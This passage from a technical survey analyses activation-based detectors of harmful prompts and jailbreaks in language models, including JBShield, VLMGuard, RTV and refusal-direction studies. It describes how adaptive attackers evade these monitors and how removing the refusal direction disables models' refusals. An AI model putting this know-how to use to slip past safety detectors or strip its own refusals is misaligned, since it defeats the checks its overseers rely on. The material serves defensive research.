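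VLMGuard avoided this error on its unusual exam questions, but its settings were chosen using 100 labelled prompts, so detectors that use only benign data may not avoid it.

### Adding harmful examples to the reference

A small number of labels can recover much of the lost performance. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the unsafe data, 1% of the new benign data and half of the familiar safe data to rescale the score separately in each cluster. The rescaled score is a_c·s(x) + b_c, where s(x) is the original score and a_c and b_c are the coefficients for cluster c. This raised the AUROC of FreqMask-KM to between 0.962 and 0.986.

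Unsafe inputs and unfamiliar benign inputs gather in different clusters. Each model had 50 to 200 clusters. Half of all unsafe inputs fell into two to nine of them, and half of the unfamiliar benign inputs fell into one to three others. The labels can therefore raise scores in the first group of clusters and lower them in the second, almost regardless of how far an input lies from its cluster's centre.

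By this point, the detector is no longer unsupervised. On LLaMA3-8B, a single cluster contained more than 60,000 unsafe inputs, so 1% of the unsafe data is at least 600 labelled examples. That is more than Llorente-Saguer needed for a strong linear probe. The test also used the same two benign data sets as the calibration, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform on a third.

Representational Contrastive Scoring also adds harmful examples to the reference. The simplest score of this kind subtracts a prompt's squared distance to the harmful group from its squared distance to the benign group:

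score(x) = d_benign(x)² − d_harmful(x)²

In the earlier two-axis example, benign prompts have a standard deviation of 10 along the language axis, and harmful prompts are shifted by 11 units along the other axis, where the standard deviation is 1. Suppose a benign Swahili prompt lies at (60, 0). It is six standard deviations from the benign mean, so Mahalanobis distance would flag it. But its squared distance is 36 to the benign group and 157 to the harmful group, and the difference gives a score of −121, the same as for a prompt at the benign mean. A harmful prompt scores 121 in either language, because the shift along the language axis adds the same amount to both squared distances and cancels out.

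A new kind of harm, shifted by 13 units along a third axis, also scores −121. The shift cancels out, as the change of language did, so the detector misses the new harm. If both groups have the same covariance Σ and their means are μ_B (benign) and μ_H (harmful), the score of an activation x equals 2(μ_H − μ_B)ᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. This is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so the detector is a linear probe. The harmful examples remove the false alarms by making the detector ignore some departures from the benign reference, including a kind of harm absent from those examples.

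### Filtering out the unusual part

Defenders can also try to remove whatever is unusual about a prompt instead of flagging it. *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) does this with the random-matrix limit described earlier, the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce. It applies this limit to a model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input.

EigenShield treats eigenvectors above this limit as candidates for meaningful directions. It ranks them by how stable they are under attack, keeps the most stable 75%, and projects each input onto the ones it keeps. The model then processes the projected input.

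EigenShield assumes that the directions of greatest variance carry ordinary meaning and that the attack lies elsewhere. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind backdoor detectors such as spectral signatures, which search for the attack in those directions. EigenShield's assumption is plausible for small changes to an image or a string of optimised characters, but less so for a harmful request in ordinary words, because the request is harmful through its meaning.

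In simulations, filtering reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 5% when the attack was perpendicular to the directions the filter kept. The rate fell only to 20% when the angle between them was 60 degrees, and to 45% at 30 degrees. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that no projection can remove an attack that lies within the directions it keeps.

Their theory also overstates how accurately those directions can be estimated. They state that the estimated directions converge to the true ones as the number of embeddings n and their dimension p grow together. But under random-matrix theory, a gap between the estimated and true directions remains if the signal strength and the ratio p/n stay fixed. With 4,096 dimensions, 5,000 embeddings and a signal at the minimum strength the theorem allows, the estimated direction would be about 29 degrees off.

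Reported attack success fell from 55.6% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82.3% to 5.8% on GPT-2. But the experiments measured harm with Perspective API, a classifier for toxic language, which can miss a polite and accurate answer to a dangerous question. The check on clean inputs also measured toxicity, not whether the answers were still useful, so a filter that made the model vaguer or less coherent could do well on both measures.

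## What the methods show about how models represent harm

When a score computed from activations separates harmful prompts from benign ones, it is tempting to conclude that the model has a concept of harm. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The score separates the two groups, so they differ along some direction in activation space.
2. That direction stands for harm, and not for something that merely accompanies harm in the test data.
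3. The direction affects how the model responds.

Spectral scores can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when the two groups have the same mean. The scores usually square each projection, so a difference in spread can be enough. If both groups are Gaussian with the same mean along some direction, but harmful prompts have three times the standard deviation, the squared projection gives an AUROC of 0.80, while a linear probe along that direction does no better than chance. VLMGuard may partly rely on such a difference in spread, since it still gave harmful prompts the higher scores when they made up 90% of the data.

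The second step has several rival explanations, each with its own control:

| Rival explanation | How it could separate the groups | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Harmful prompts mention weapons or drugs more often | Harmless prompts on the same topics |
| Format | The data sets differ in sentence type, punctuation or template | Harmless prompts in the same format |
| Length | Jailbreaks are often much longer than ordinary questions | Benign prompts of the same length |
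| Refusal | The activation reflects the coming refusal, whatever its cause | Harmful prompts that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses |

### Format, topic and length

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious prompts learn surface patterns. They trained each probe on last-token activations to separate one benign data set from one malicious one. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two sets. But a simple naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases also exceeded 95% on most pairs of data sets.

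The probes did far worse on harmful prompts from other sources. On Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions recognised fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, consist mainly of commands, so the probe probably failed because it had learned to treat questions as malicious and commands as benign.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the role of format by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, but 4% after GPT-4o paraphrased them to change their form. The instructions asked for similar-sounding substitutes, which made some cleaned prompts odd English, and paraphrasing would have removed that oddity too. Topic mattered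 as well, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words.

These results are stronger evidence about the probes than about the models. A probe learns whatever most easily separates its training classes, and these probes could separate theirs without using harm. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in four data sets. So the models can distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. But the question was part of the input, and a model may judge safety only when asked, so the last-token activation of an ordinary prompt may not contain that judgment.

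To limit the same problem with format, Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before fitting probes, because punctuation alone would have separated AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly. The probes also worked on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but these sets resemble AdvBench in form, so the transfer is only partial evidence that the probes respond to harm.

Matching the format of harmful and harmless prompts is not enough if their topics still differ. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, includes an illustration that pairs a question about manufacturing illegal drugs with one about grilling salmon. Both have the same sentence structure, but a probe could separate them by detecting the topic of drugs. It would be harder to separate the first question from one about how a pharmacist recognises illegal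 drugs.

The way a detector combines tokens can make its inputs depend on prompt length. Llorente-Saguer's main probes take the largest value of each activation coordinate across all the tokens in a prompt. If those values were independent draws from a bell curve, the largest of ten would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a hundred about 2.5. Long prompts would therefore differ from short ones in every coordinate. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) stacks the activations of all prompts into one three-way array, indexed by prompt, token position and activation coordinate. Fitting prompts of different lengths into this array requires padding short ones or cutting long ones, which could also make length detectable. Reading only the last token avoids both effects, though the model may still represent length in that token's activations.

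### JBShield's paired differences

*JBShield* uses the mathematics of spectral methods, but with labels. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, define a "toxic concept" as the difference between a model's activations for harmful and benign prompts. They extract it from one layer as follows:

1. Take N harmful prompts and N benign ones, and pair them at random.
2. Subtract the last-token activation of each benign prompt from that of its harmful partner, and make these differences the rows of a matrix D.
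3. Compute the first right singular vector v of D.
4. Multiply v by the model's output matrix, which turns activations into scores for possible next tokens, and list the words with the highest scores.

A "jailbreak concept" comes from the same steps with jailbreaks in place of harmful prompts and harmful prompts in place of benign ones.

The labels change what the singular vector measures. If Σ_H and Σ_B are the covariances of the harmful and benign groups, then for random pairs the average of DᵀD/N is

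ΔΔᵀ + Σ_H + Σ_B

In an unlabelled mixture, the gap contributes ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, which is close to zero when harmful prompts are rare. Here the gap keeps its full weight, however rare harm is in real traffic, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of prompt. JBShield also doesn't centre the differences. Subtracting their average would remove Δ and leave only the spread within the groups.

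Even with labels, v may not point along the gap. In the earlier two-axis example, prompts had variance 100 along the language axis, and harmful prompts lay 11 units away along an axis with variance 1. The paired differences have an average square of 200 along the language axis and 123 along the harm axis, so v points along the language axis. It would point along the harm axis only if the gap exceeded 14 units, which is still much less than the 46 units required for an unlabelled mixture at ε = 0.05. The difference between the two group averages has no such threshold. With 30 prompts of each kind, it would typically be about 13 degrees off the harm axis, and more prompts would reduce the error.

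For layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the directions decode to these words:

| Harmful prompts used | "Toxic" direction | "Jailbreak" direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical | |
| GCG (machine-optimised suffixes) | caution, warning, disclaimer, warn | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan |
| SAA (templates plus optimised suffixes) | sure, Sure, sorry, assured | sure, Sure, mystery, CHANT |
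| AutoDAN (optimised role-play) | character, persona, caution, disclaimer | character, protagon, persona, imagined |
| Zulu translation | translate, sorry, transl, Translation | CHANT, translate, IMIT, translated |
| Base64 encoding | decode, base, received, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received, reception |
| Puzzler (indirect clues) | bekan, implement, pdata, erste | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat |

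Zhang, Zhai and colleagues conclude that models recognise harm inside jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks add a second signal favouring compliance. The GCG row fits the first claim well, and "sure" in the SAA row fits the second. But "decode", "translate" and "persona" describe the format of the attack, and the Puzzler words suggest neither harm nor compliance. Format is bound to appear in these rows, because the differences are taken between ordinary benign prompts and harmful prompts that also have an unusual format. Encoded or translated harmless requests would be the natural control for format.

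The decoding method also favours words that could begin a reply. At the last token of a prompt, the model predicts the start of its reply, and the output matrix converts a direction into next-token scores. "Caution", "sorry" and "unfortunately" are plausible first words of a refusal, so the "toxic" direction may reflect the coming reply as much as the content of the prompt.

For a new prompt, the difference matrix has one row, the prompt's activation minus the benign average, and its singular vector is that row scaled to length 1. JBShield therefore only has to measure the cosine between this difference and the "toxic" direction. It also measures the cosine between the prompt's difference from the harmful average and the "jailbreak" direction, and flags the prompt if both cosines exceed their thresholds. Average accuracy was 95% across nine attacks and five models. On Mistral-7B, ten calibration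 prompts of each kind were enough for 99% accuracy on Base64 and Zulu, which have distinctive formats. Accuracy on PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, was only 55% with ten prompts and 84% with 30.

When JBShield detects a jailbreak, it also adds the "toxic" direction to the model's activations and subtracts the "jailbreak" direction, which lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. This is evidence for the third step of the inference, that the directions affect the response. It is weaker evidence for the second step, because a direction that only triggered refusals would have the same effect.

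### The refusal direction

Such a direction exists in many chat models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 of them, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the average activation for 128 harmful instructions minus the average for 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. From these candidates they chose the vector r that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, they made two changes to the activations x:

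removal: x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x), at every layer and token

addition: x′ = x + r, at one layer and every token

Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results are evidence against the simplest objection, that the direction records only format, such as punctuation, because removing such a direction should not disable refusals.

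Removing r did not always make models comply with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights to remove r permanently and tested the edited models on HarmBench. Attack success was 79% for Qwen 7B with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). For Llama-2 7B, it was 23% with the default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 80% without it. A model can apparently also refuse through a mechanism that doesn't depend on r.

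The experiments do not establish what r represents. After r was added to its activations, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The intervention may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal, after which the model produced the kind of reason that usually follows one.

### Harmfulness apart from refusal

Chat models sometimes answer plainly harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activations for these mistakes with those for two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They made the comparison at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template.

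Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the refused harmful group at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the answered harmless group at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activations grouped prompts by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model would refuse at the second. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between the two resulting directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

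The low cosine alone would be weak evidence, because a model may use its coordinates differently at different token positions. Zhao and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment, in which they added a question to each prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. A model that represents the request as harmful should answer "Certainly", which is normally a word of compliance. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal even when they give the wrong answer.

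Most detectors read the last token of the whole prompt, where the refusal signal dominates in these results. Such a detector may perform well on requests that the model refuses anyway but fail on successful jailbreaks, where detection would be most useful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Their detector, Latent Guard, compares prompts at the end of the instruction. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier.

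A second kind of evidence comes from abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed. Llorente-Saguer found that the AUROC of probes differed by at most 0.003 between chat models and their abliterated versions, and LatentBiopsy also kept working on abliterated models. These detectors are therefore picking up more than the coming refusal. They could still be detecting differences in format between the harmful and benign prompts, since those differences were the same for every version of the model.

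### One direction or several

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for such directions and found cones of them. Each cone contains all mixtures of a few basic directions with non-negative weights, and every direction inside it can control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) still treats the number of dimensions as an open question.

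Successful steering is weak evidence of how many directions a model's refusals depend on. If a model refuses whenever a weighted sum w·x of its activations exceeds a threshold, adding enough of any direction r for which w·r is positive will cause a refusal. In a space of thousands of dimensions, many nearly perpendicular directions meet this condition, even though the model's rule depends on only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this account. Eleven categories of refusal had distinct directions, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

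Models may represent harmfulness in more varied ways than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. This makes sense because different kinds of harmful request have different content, but a model can refuse them all in the same words.

That variety hurts a spectral detector more than a probe. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of harm, each shifted by 10 standard deviations in its own perpendicular direction. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, each kind raises the variance along its direction by only 1%, which is too small to find with an eigenvector in thousands of dimensions. But a probe trained on labels can use the sum of the ten directions, along which every kind of harm lies 10/√10, or about 3.2, standard deviations from the benign prompts. This gives an AUROC of about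 0.99, so a single probe can detect all ten kinds even though harm isn't one-dimensional.

Llorente-Saguer's measurements of how models represent harm depended heavily on the method. Probes fitted to the maximum over tokens and to the last token of the template gave directions 73 degrees apart in the same layer, yet each separated the groups well on the other's activations (AUROC 0.91 to 0.99). With the first method, the signal was fairly concentrated. When Llorente-Saguer removed the difference between the group averages and fitted a new probe, the AUROC fell to an average of 0.598 over four chat models. A probe's direction is therefore one way of reading the difference between the groups, and the angle between two such directions is a poor measure of how many concepts the model represents.

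### Signals that survive a successful jailbreak

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, signs of harm should remain in its activations even when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for these signs in individual attention heads. A head's output o passes through a matrix W_O before it joins the residual stream, so its contribution along the refusal direction r is (W_O o)·r, which equals o·(W_Oᵀr). The vector W_Oᵀr is therefore that head's own version of the refusal direction. They measured how far each head's output shifted along this vector from the benign average, first for harmful requests and then for the same requests hidden by a jailbreak.

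The analysis covers only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. About 10,000 attacks yielded 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. Of the 416 attention heads examined in Llama-3, 80 responded to harmful requests about equally with and without the jailbreak. Another 21, mostly in early layers, responded less with the jailbreak, and 17, mostly in middle layers, responded more.

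When Yin and colleagues pushed eight of the 21 weakened heads away from the refusal direction, Llama-3 answered 95% of the plain harmful requests it had previously refused. When they did the same to 21 random heads, it answered only 4%. This is strong evidence that the weakened heads affect the response, though real jailbreaks may work in other ways too.

The evidence that the 17 strengthened heads carry a signal of harm is weaker. Yin and colleagues split each head's response into contributions from the harmful request's tokens and the jailbreak template's tokens. The request's tokens contributed about equally to the weakened and strengthened heads. The template's tokens lowered the weakened heads' responses by about 1.5 benign standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' responses by about the same amount. The strengthened heads may therefore respond to the template itself, either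 because it signals an attack or because its format is unusual. Putting the same templates around harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations.

The signal also weakened under attack. The average absolute response in the middle layers was 28% lower for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests in Llama-3, and 44% lower in Llama-2. Absolute values also count heads that point away from refusal, so they may overstate how much of the original signal remained. *HARC* (2026) emphasizes this weakening more, attributing jailbreaks to the suppression of the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer.

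In most cases, the activations still contained enough information to detect harmful prompts. Yin and colleagues built a detector by combining the responses of many components, chosen because they separated labelled harmful prompts from benign ones, and tested it on ten data sets. They measured F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, averaged over the harmful and benign classes. On Gemma-2B, the detector scored 0.853, compared with 0.470 for using the model's own refusals as the detector. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were 0.888 and 0.797. The activations therefore distinguish many harmful prompts that the models go on to answer. Because the ten data sets come from varied sources, a single quirk of format is unlikely to explain all the results.

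*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows prompts through the layers instead of examining heads. Its detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, MTK ranks the references by distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest benign ones. For example, if twelve harmful references are closer than any benign one, the nearest benign reference has rank 13. The ranks from all the layers form a trajectory, and MTK flags prompts whose trajectories are unlike those of benign prompts.

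Benign prompts stayed near other benign prompts throughout. Jailbreaks made with AutoDAN lay closer to harmful prompts in the middle layers (around 16 to 20) and moved towards benign ones after about layer 22. This is consistent with the model representing the harmful request before the jailbreak's effect on the response becomes dominant. Liu and colleagues describe a similar "recognition–enforcement gap", based on probes that were up to 99% accurate in intermediate layers. They caution that the probes do not establish that the model uses the information they detect, and Kadali and Papalexakis say the same of their own results.

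MTK also includes a control for topic. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% of GCG jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, so alarming vocabulary alone can't explain the result. But a quarter of the benign references were harmless prompts with alarming words, which gave the detector examples of what not to flag. The GCG jailbreaks also contained machine-optimised suffixes, which the harmless prompts lacked. Comparing plain harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones would test more directly whether the trajectories reflect harm.

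### Readable without being a main source of variance

These experiments support a limited version of the inference. In several chat models, activations distinguish many harmful prompts from benign ones, and the difference does not merely reflect that the model is about to refuse. The reply experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence that a model uses such a signal. The researchers found the directions using labels, not an unsupervised spectral score, and then tested them by changing the activations or by separating harm from refusal.

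A supervised probe can work well even when harmful prompts change the covariance far too little to reveal them. Llorente-Saguer's best probe had an average AUROC of 0.982, which for Gaussian groups with equal spread corresponds to a gap of about three standard deviations along the probe's direction. That gap more than triples the variance along the direction if half the prompts are harmful, but raises it by only 0.9% if one in a thousand is. The probe's AUROC is the same in both cases. When one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the top eigenvector would point towards harm only if harmless prompts already varied most in that direction.

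In these models, the direction between the average harmful and benign activations lay 82 degrees from the first principal component of benign prompts, so only about 2% of its squared length lay along that component. Scoring prompts by the component gave an AUROC of 0.665 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even this slightly overstates the method's performance, because Llorente-Saguer reversed the score wherever that improved the result on the test data.

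In VLMGuard's measurements, by contrast, the top three directions contain more than half of the gap's squared length, even at ε = 0.5%. VLMGuard used different models, prompts and token positions, and chose the layer using labelled prompts. There is probably no general answer to whether harm lies along the main directions of variation. Even when a spectral detector succeeds, its direction may reflect topic or format. A detector may also fail although the model represents the difference clearly, because the unlabelled data give no reason to choose the direction that captures it.

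## What an attacker who knows the detector can do

Most of the harmful prompts in published tests come from attackers who were not trying to get past the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works and designs the input to evade it. This knowledge is often easy to get, because researchers publish their methods and anyone with the same open model can compute the defender's scores.

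### The attacker influences the gap

The lemma on spectral separability assumes a large gap between the groups, ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, but does not show that harmful prompts have one. An attacker can send fewer harmful prompts, which lowers ε and so raises the required gap, and can make them resemble benign prompts, which reduces the actual gap.

The bound behind VLMGuard depends on the gap in the same way. Suppose ε is 0.005 and the gap lies entirely along the one direction the score uses. Harmful prompts then score higher than benign ones on average by at least 0.99‖Δ‖² − 2σ², which is 1.96σ² when the gap is 2σ. If an attacker halves the gap, this minimum falls to −1.01σ². The detector may still work, but the bound no longer guarantees that harmful prompts score higher on average.

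The guarantee for robust mean estimation does not have this weakness, because it holds wherever the adversary puts the planted points. A detector built from the same mathematics may not have this protection.

### Why protection for the mean does not carry over

In robust mean estimation, an adversary does damage by shifting the mean, and a planted point shifts it only in proportion to its distance from the mean. Planted points that shift the mean also add variance. If a filter allows an excess variance of λ, planted points that make up a fraction ε of the data can therefore be at most about √(λ/ε) from the mean and can shift it by at most about √(ελ).

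The table shows these limits for λ = 1, with the clean standard deviation as the unit of distance.

| Share planted (ε) | Greatest distance that avoids deletion | Largest shift of the mean | Planted points among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 500 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.03 | 10 |

A smaller group of planted points can lie further out without being deleted, but it shifts the mean less. Points planted exactly at the clean mean are impossible to detect but do no damage. Because the attacker has to choose between hiding and doing harm, the filter can miss outliers without the mean being badly distorted. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) includes a proof that the sample mean is stable when the filter removes nothing. *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* (2024) relies on a similar certificate, but neither result implies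 that the remaining points are clean.

A harmful prompt does its damage without shifting a mean. Instructions for breaking into a hospital's network are just as dangerous when the prompt's activation lies at the benign mean. The last column of the table matters to someone screening prompts, and it doesn't shrink when harmful prompts move closer to benign ones. An attacker who hides perfectly can't corrupt a mean estimate, but hiding may not reduce the harm a prompt does at all.

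Poisoned training examples are an intermediate case. The model has to learn something from them, and in the image classifiers a well-learned trigger usually produced a large gap. But Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer differently for two groups of names without producing a gap that detectors could use.

To protect as well as the filter protects the mean, a detector would have to measure something that an attacker can't make look normal without spoiling the attack. Robust statistics can't supply such a quantity, because whether one exists depends on how the model works.

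### Tests with informed attackers

Detectors that worked well against ordinary attacks have often failed against attackers who know how they work. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, note that poisoning designed to avoid separation in the activations defeats defences that rely on that separation. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found that a Mahalanobis detector on image features flagged 100% of a set of heavily altered images, but that an adaptive attacker evaded it without weakening the attack. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, report in their review of earlier work that Mahalanobis detectors on language-model activations have failed too. They also attacked JBShield, which compares a prompt's activation with a "toxic" and a "jailbreak" direction. Their adaptive attack had a success rate of up to 53.4% on Llama-3-8B,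 where the JBShield paper had reported 0% for standard attacks of the same type.

Derya and Sunar point out that having many dimensions offers little protection, since the Mahalanobis detectors that failed used thousands. A detector reduces them all to one score, and very different activations can have the same score. The attacker needs to find only one of these activations that also produces a harmful answer.

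### VLMGuard under attack

Fang and colleagues tested VLMGuard against an attacker who knows its weights, singular vectors and threshold. They used the detector trained for their third test, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ε = 0.005, without retraining it. In one attack, the harmful request appeared as text inside the image. In another, the attacker used full knowledge of the detector to make small changes to the image. The table shows AUROC for VLMGuard and two earlier detectors that also use activations.

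| Detector | No adaptive attack | Request inside the image | Image altered to evade detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMGuard | 0.920 | 0.957 | 0.824 |
| ASTRA | 0.735 | 0.614 | 0.558 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.760 | 0.599 | 0.489 |

VLMGuard detected harmful requests better when the attack placed them inside images than when there was no attack. This may be because every attacked prompt had the same unusual format, an image of plain text with a generic instruction to follow the text. Without harmless requests in that format as a control, the result doesn't show that the detector recognised harm in the image.

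On the altered images, which are a harder test, the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.824. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread in both groups, this would reduce the share of harmful inputs caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 37% to 16%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the real scores may not be Gaussian. The attacker also left the text unchanged and could make only small changes to the image, so a less restricted attacker might do better. Fang and colleagues describe the attack as one on VLMGuard, and it is unclear whether the other two detectors in the comparison faced images designed to evade them.

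A third attack used paraphrases that the attacker selected for their low scores. VLMGuard gave them an average score of 0.887, compared with 0.641 from HiddenDetect and 0.630 from ASTRA. These averages are hard to interpret because a detector that scored every prompt 0.9, harmful or harmless, would rank above all three. The share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate would have been more informative.

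None of the three attacks involved VLMGuard's training data, which consists of unlabelled prompts from users, some of whom may be attackers. The filters in robust statistics are designed for data that an adversary has corrupted, but VLMGuard computes its singular vectors only once, from all the data.

Fang and colleagues recommend treating their detector's output as a soft signal for human review and as one of several layers of defence, partly because attackers can study a published method.

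### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar's reply to their own attack is a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, on the theory that an attacker can't suppress refusal and still look harmless at all of them. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, it works as follows:

1. Compute a refusal direction rₗ at each of layers 18, 25 and 32 from the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
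2. For a new prompt x, take the activation h at each of the last five tokens in those layers, and compute its cosine with the refusal direction, cos(rₗ, h). This gives a "fingerprint" of 15 numbers.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from this fingerprint to the average harmless one, d₊(x), and to the average harmful one, d₋(x).
4. Flag the prompt if the smaller distance, M(x) = min(d₊(x), d₋(x)), exceeds a threshold set to flag 5% of the calibration prompts.

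RTV looks for prompts that resemble neither typical harmful prompts nor typical harmless ones. It deliberately lets plain harmful requests through, because the model should refuse them anyway. It needs labelled harmful and harmless prompts but no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 jailbreak examples from each family of attacks.

Using 15 numbers also makes the covariance much easier to estimate, because the matrix has only 120 distinct entries, compared with more than 8 million in 4,096 dimensions. With shrinkage, the detector caught every jailbreak in the main test using 20 prompts of each kind, and 79% using 10 of each.

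That test used 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught all of the prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. Derya and Sunar then designed two attacks on RTV itself, in which the attacker had RTV's calibration data and threshold. The stronger one succeeded on 7% of requests, compared with 47% for the attack on JBShield, and took 13 times as many steps. The 47% is a share of all 100 requests, while the 53.4% success rate against JBShield counts only the 88 for which that attack produced a candidate prompt.

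### Does evasion conflict with the attack?

Derya and Sunar attribute this result to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. In their account, suppressing refusal pushes the cosines at layer 18 to zero or below, while passing RTV requires positive cosines like those of a harmless prompt.

Their measurements do not quite fit this account. At layer 18, plain harmful requests had strongly negative cosines, harmless prompts had mildly positive ones, and the jailbreaks that evaded JBShield were near zero. Suppressing refusal had therefore moved the jailbreaks towards the harmless prompts. In the attacks on RTV, every prompt that passed the detector also got the model to comply. If evading the detector and getting the model to comply were directly opposed, some prompts should have passed the detector but failed as attacks.

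A more likely explanation is that looking harmless takes much more than not triggering a refusal. About 95% of the attacks suppressed refusal, but few matched all 15 cosines in the combinations that harmless prompts produce. By layer 32, the jailbreaks that had beaten JBShield were moving back towards the harmful group. Attackers may therefore struggle because they have to control several layers at once. This is untested, because the attacks designed for RTV were run only against the full version. Against the earlier attack, layer 18 alone caught 98% of jailbreaks.

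Successful jailbreaks avoid refusal, but so do harmless prompts, so the absence of refusal alone doesn't make a jailbreak look unusual. Evading the detector would truly conflict with jailbreaking the model only if the detector used a signal that the attacker couldn't remove without also preventing the model from understanding the request. Zhao and colleagues found a representation of harmfulness, separate from refusal, that might be such a signal, but RTV doesn't measure it directly.

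Attackers could also do better than the 7% success rate. That figure comes from 100 requests, so the true rate for this attack could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Most failed attempts stopped at a fixed limit on the number of steps. The successful ones finished much sooner on average, which Derya and Sunar take as a sign that some requests are naturally easier to disguise. If so, an attacker who would accept any of several harmful answers could choose the easiest request. For example, if each of 20 requests had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 77%.

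Some attackers can get past RTV without knowing about it. It caught only 58% of the fluent jailbreaks from PAIR and 72% of those from AutoDAN, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%, respectively. RTV caught every prompt in attacks with conspicuous formats, such as Zulu translation and Base64 encoding. Derya and Sunar tested only one model and did not test attackers who can change the model's input embeddings directly.

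MTK, a detector by Zhang and colleagues, also follows a prompt through many layers. They report that it still caught 85% of jailbreaks under adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B, which they attribute to patterns across layers that are hard to imitate. Two methods that use several layers have now held up better than JBShield did. But in both cases the same researchers designed the defence and the attacks on it, and independent attackers may find weaknesses they missed.

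### Testing batches and measuring parameter sensitivity

A two-sample test limits how far an attacker can shift a whole batch of prompts. If it raises an alarm at five standard errors along a known direction, and a share ε of the n prompts is shifted by δ standard deviations, the alarm sounds when

εδ√n > 5

An account that sends 100 harmful prompts must keep their average shift below half a standard deviation to avoid the alarm, a much stricter limit than a detector can impose on a single prompt. Monitoring the average could also catch attackers who try many variants on the live service, because each failed attempt adds to the evidence.

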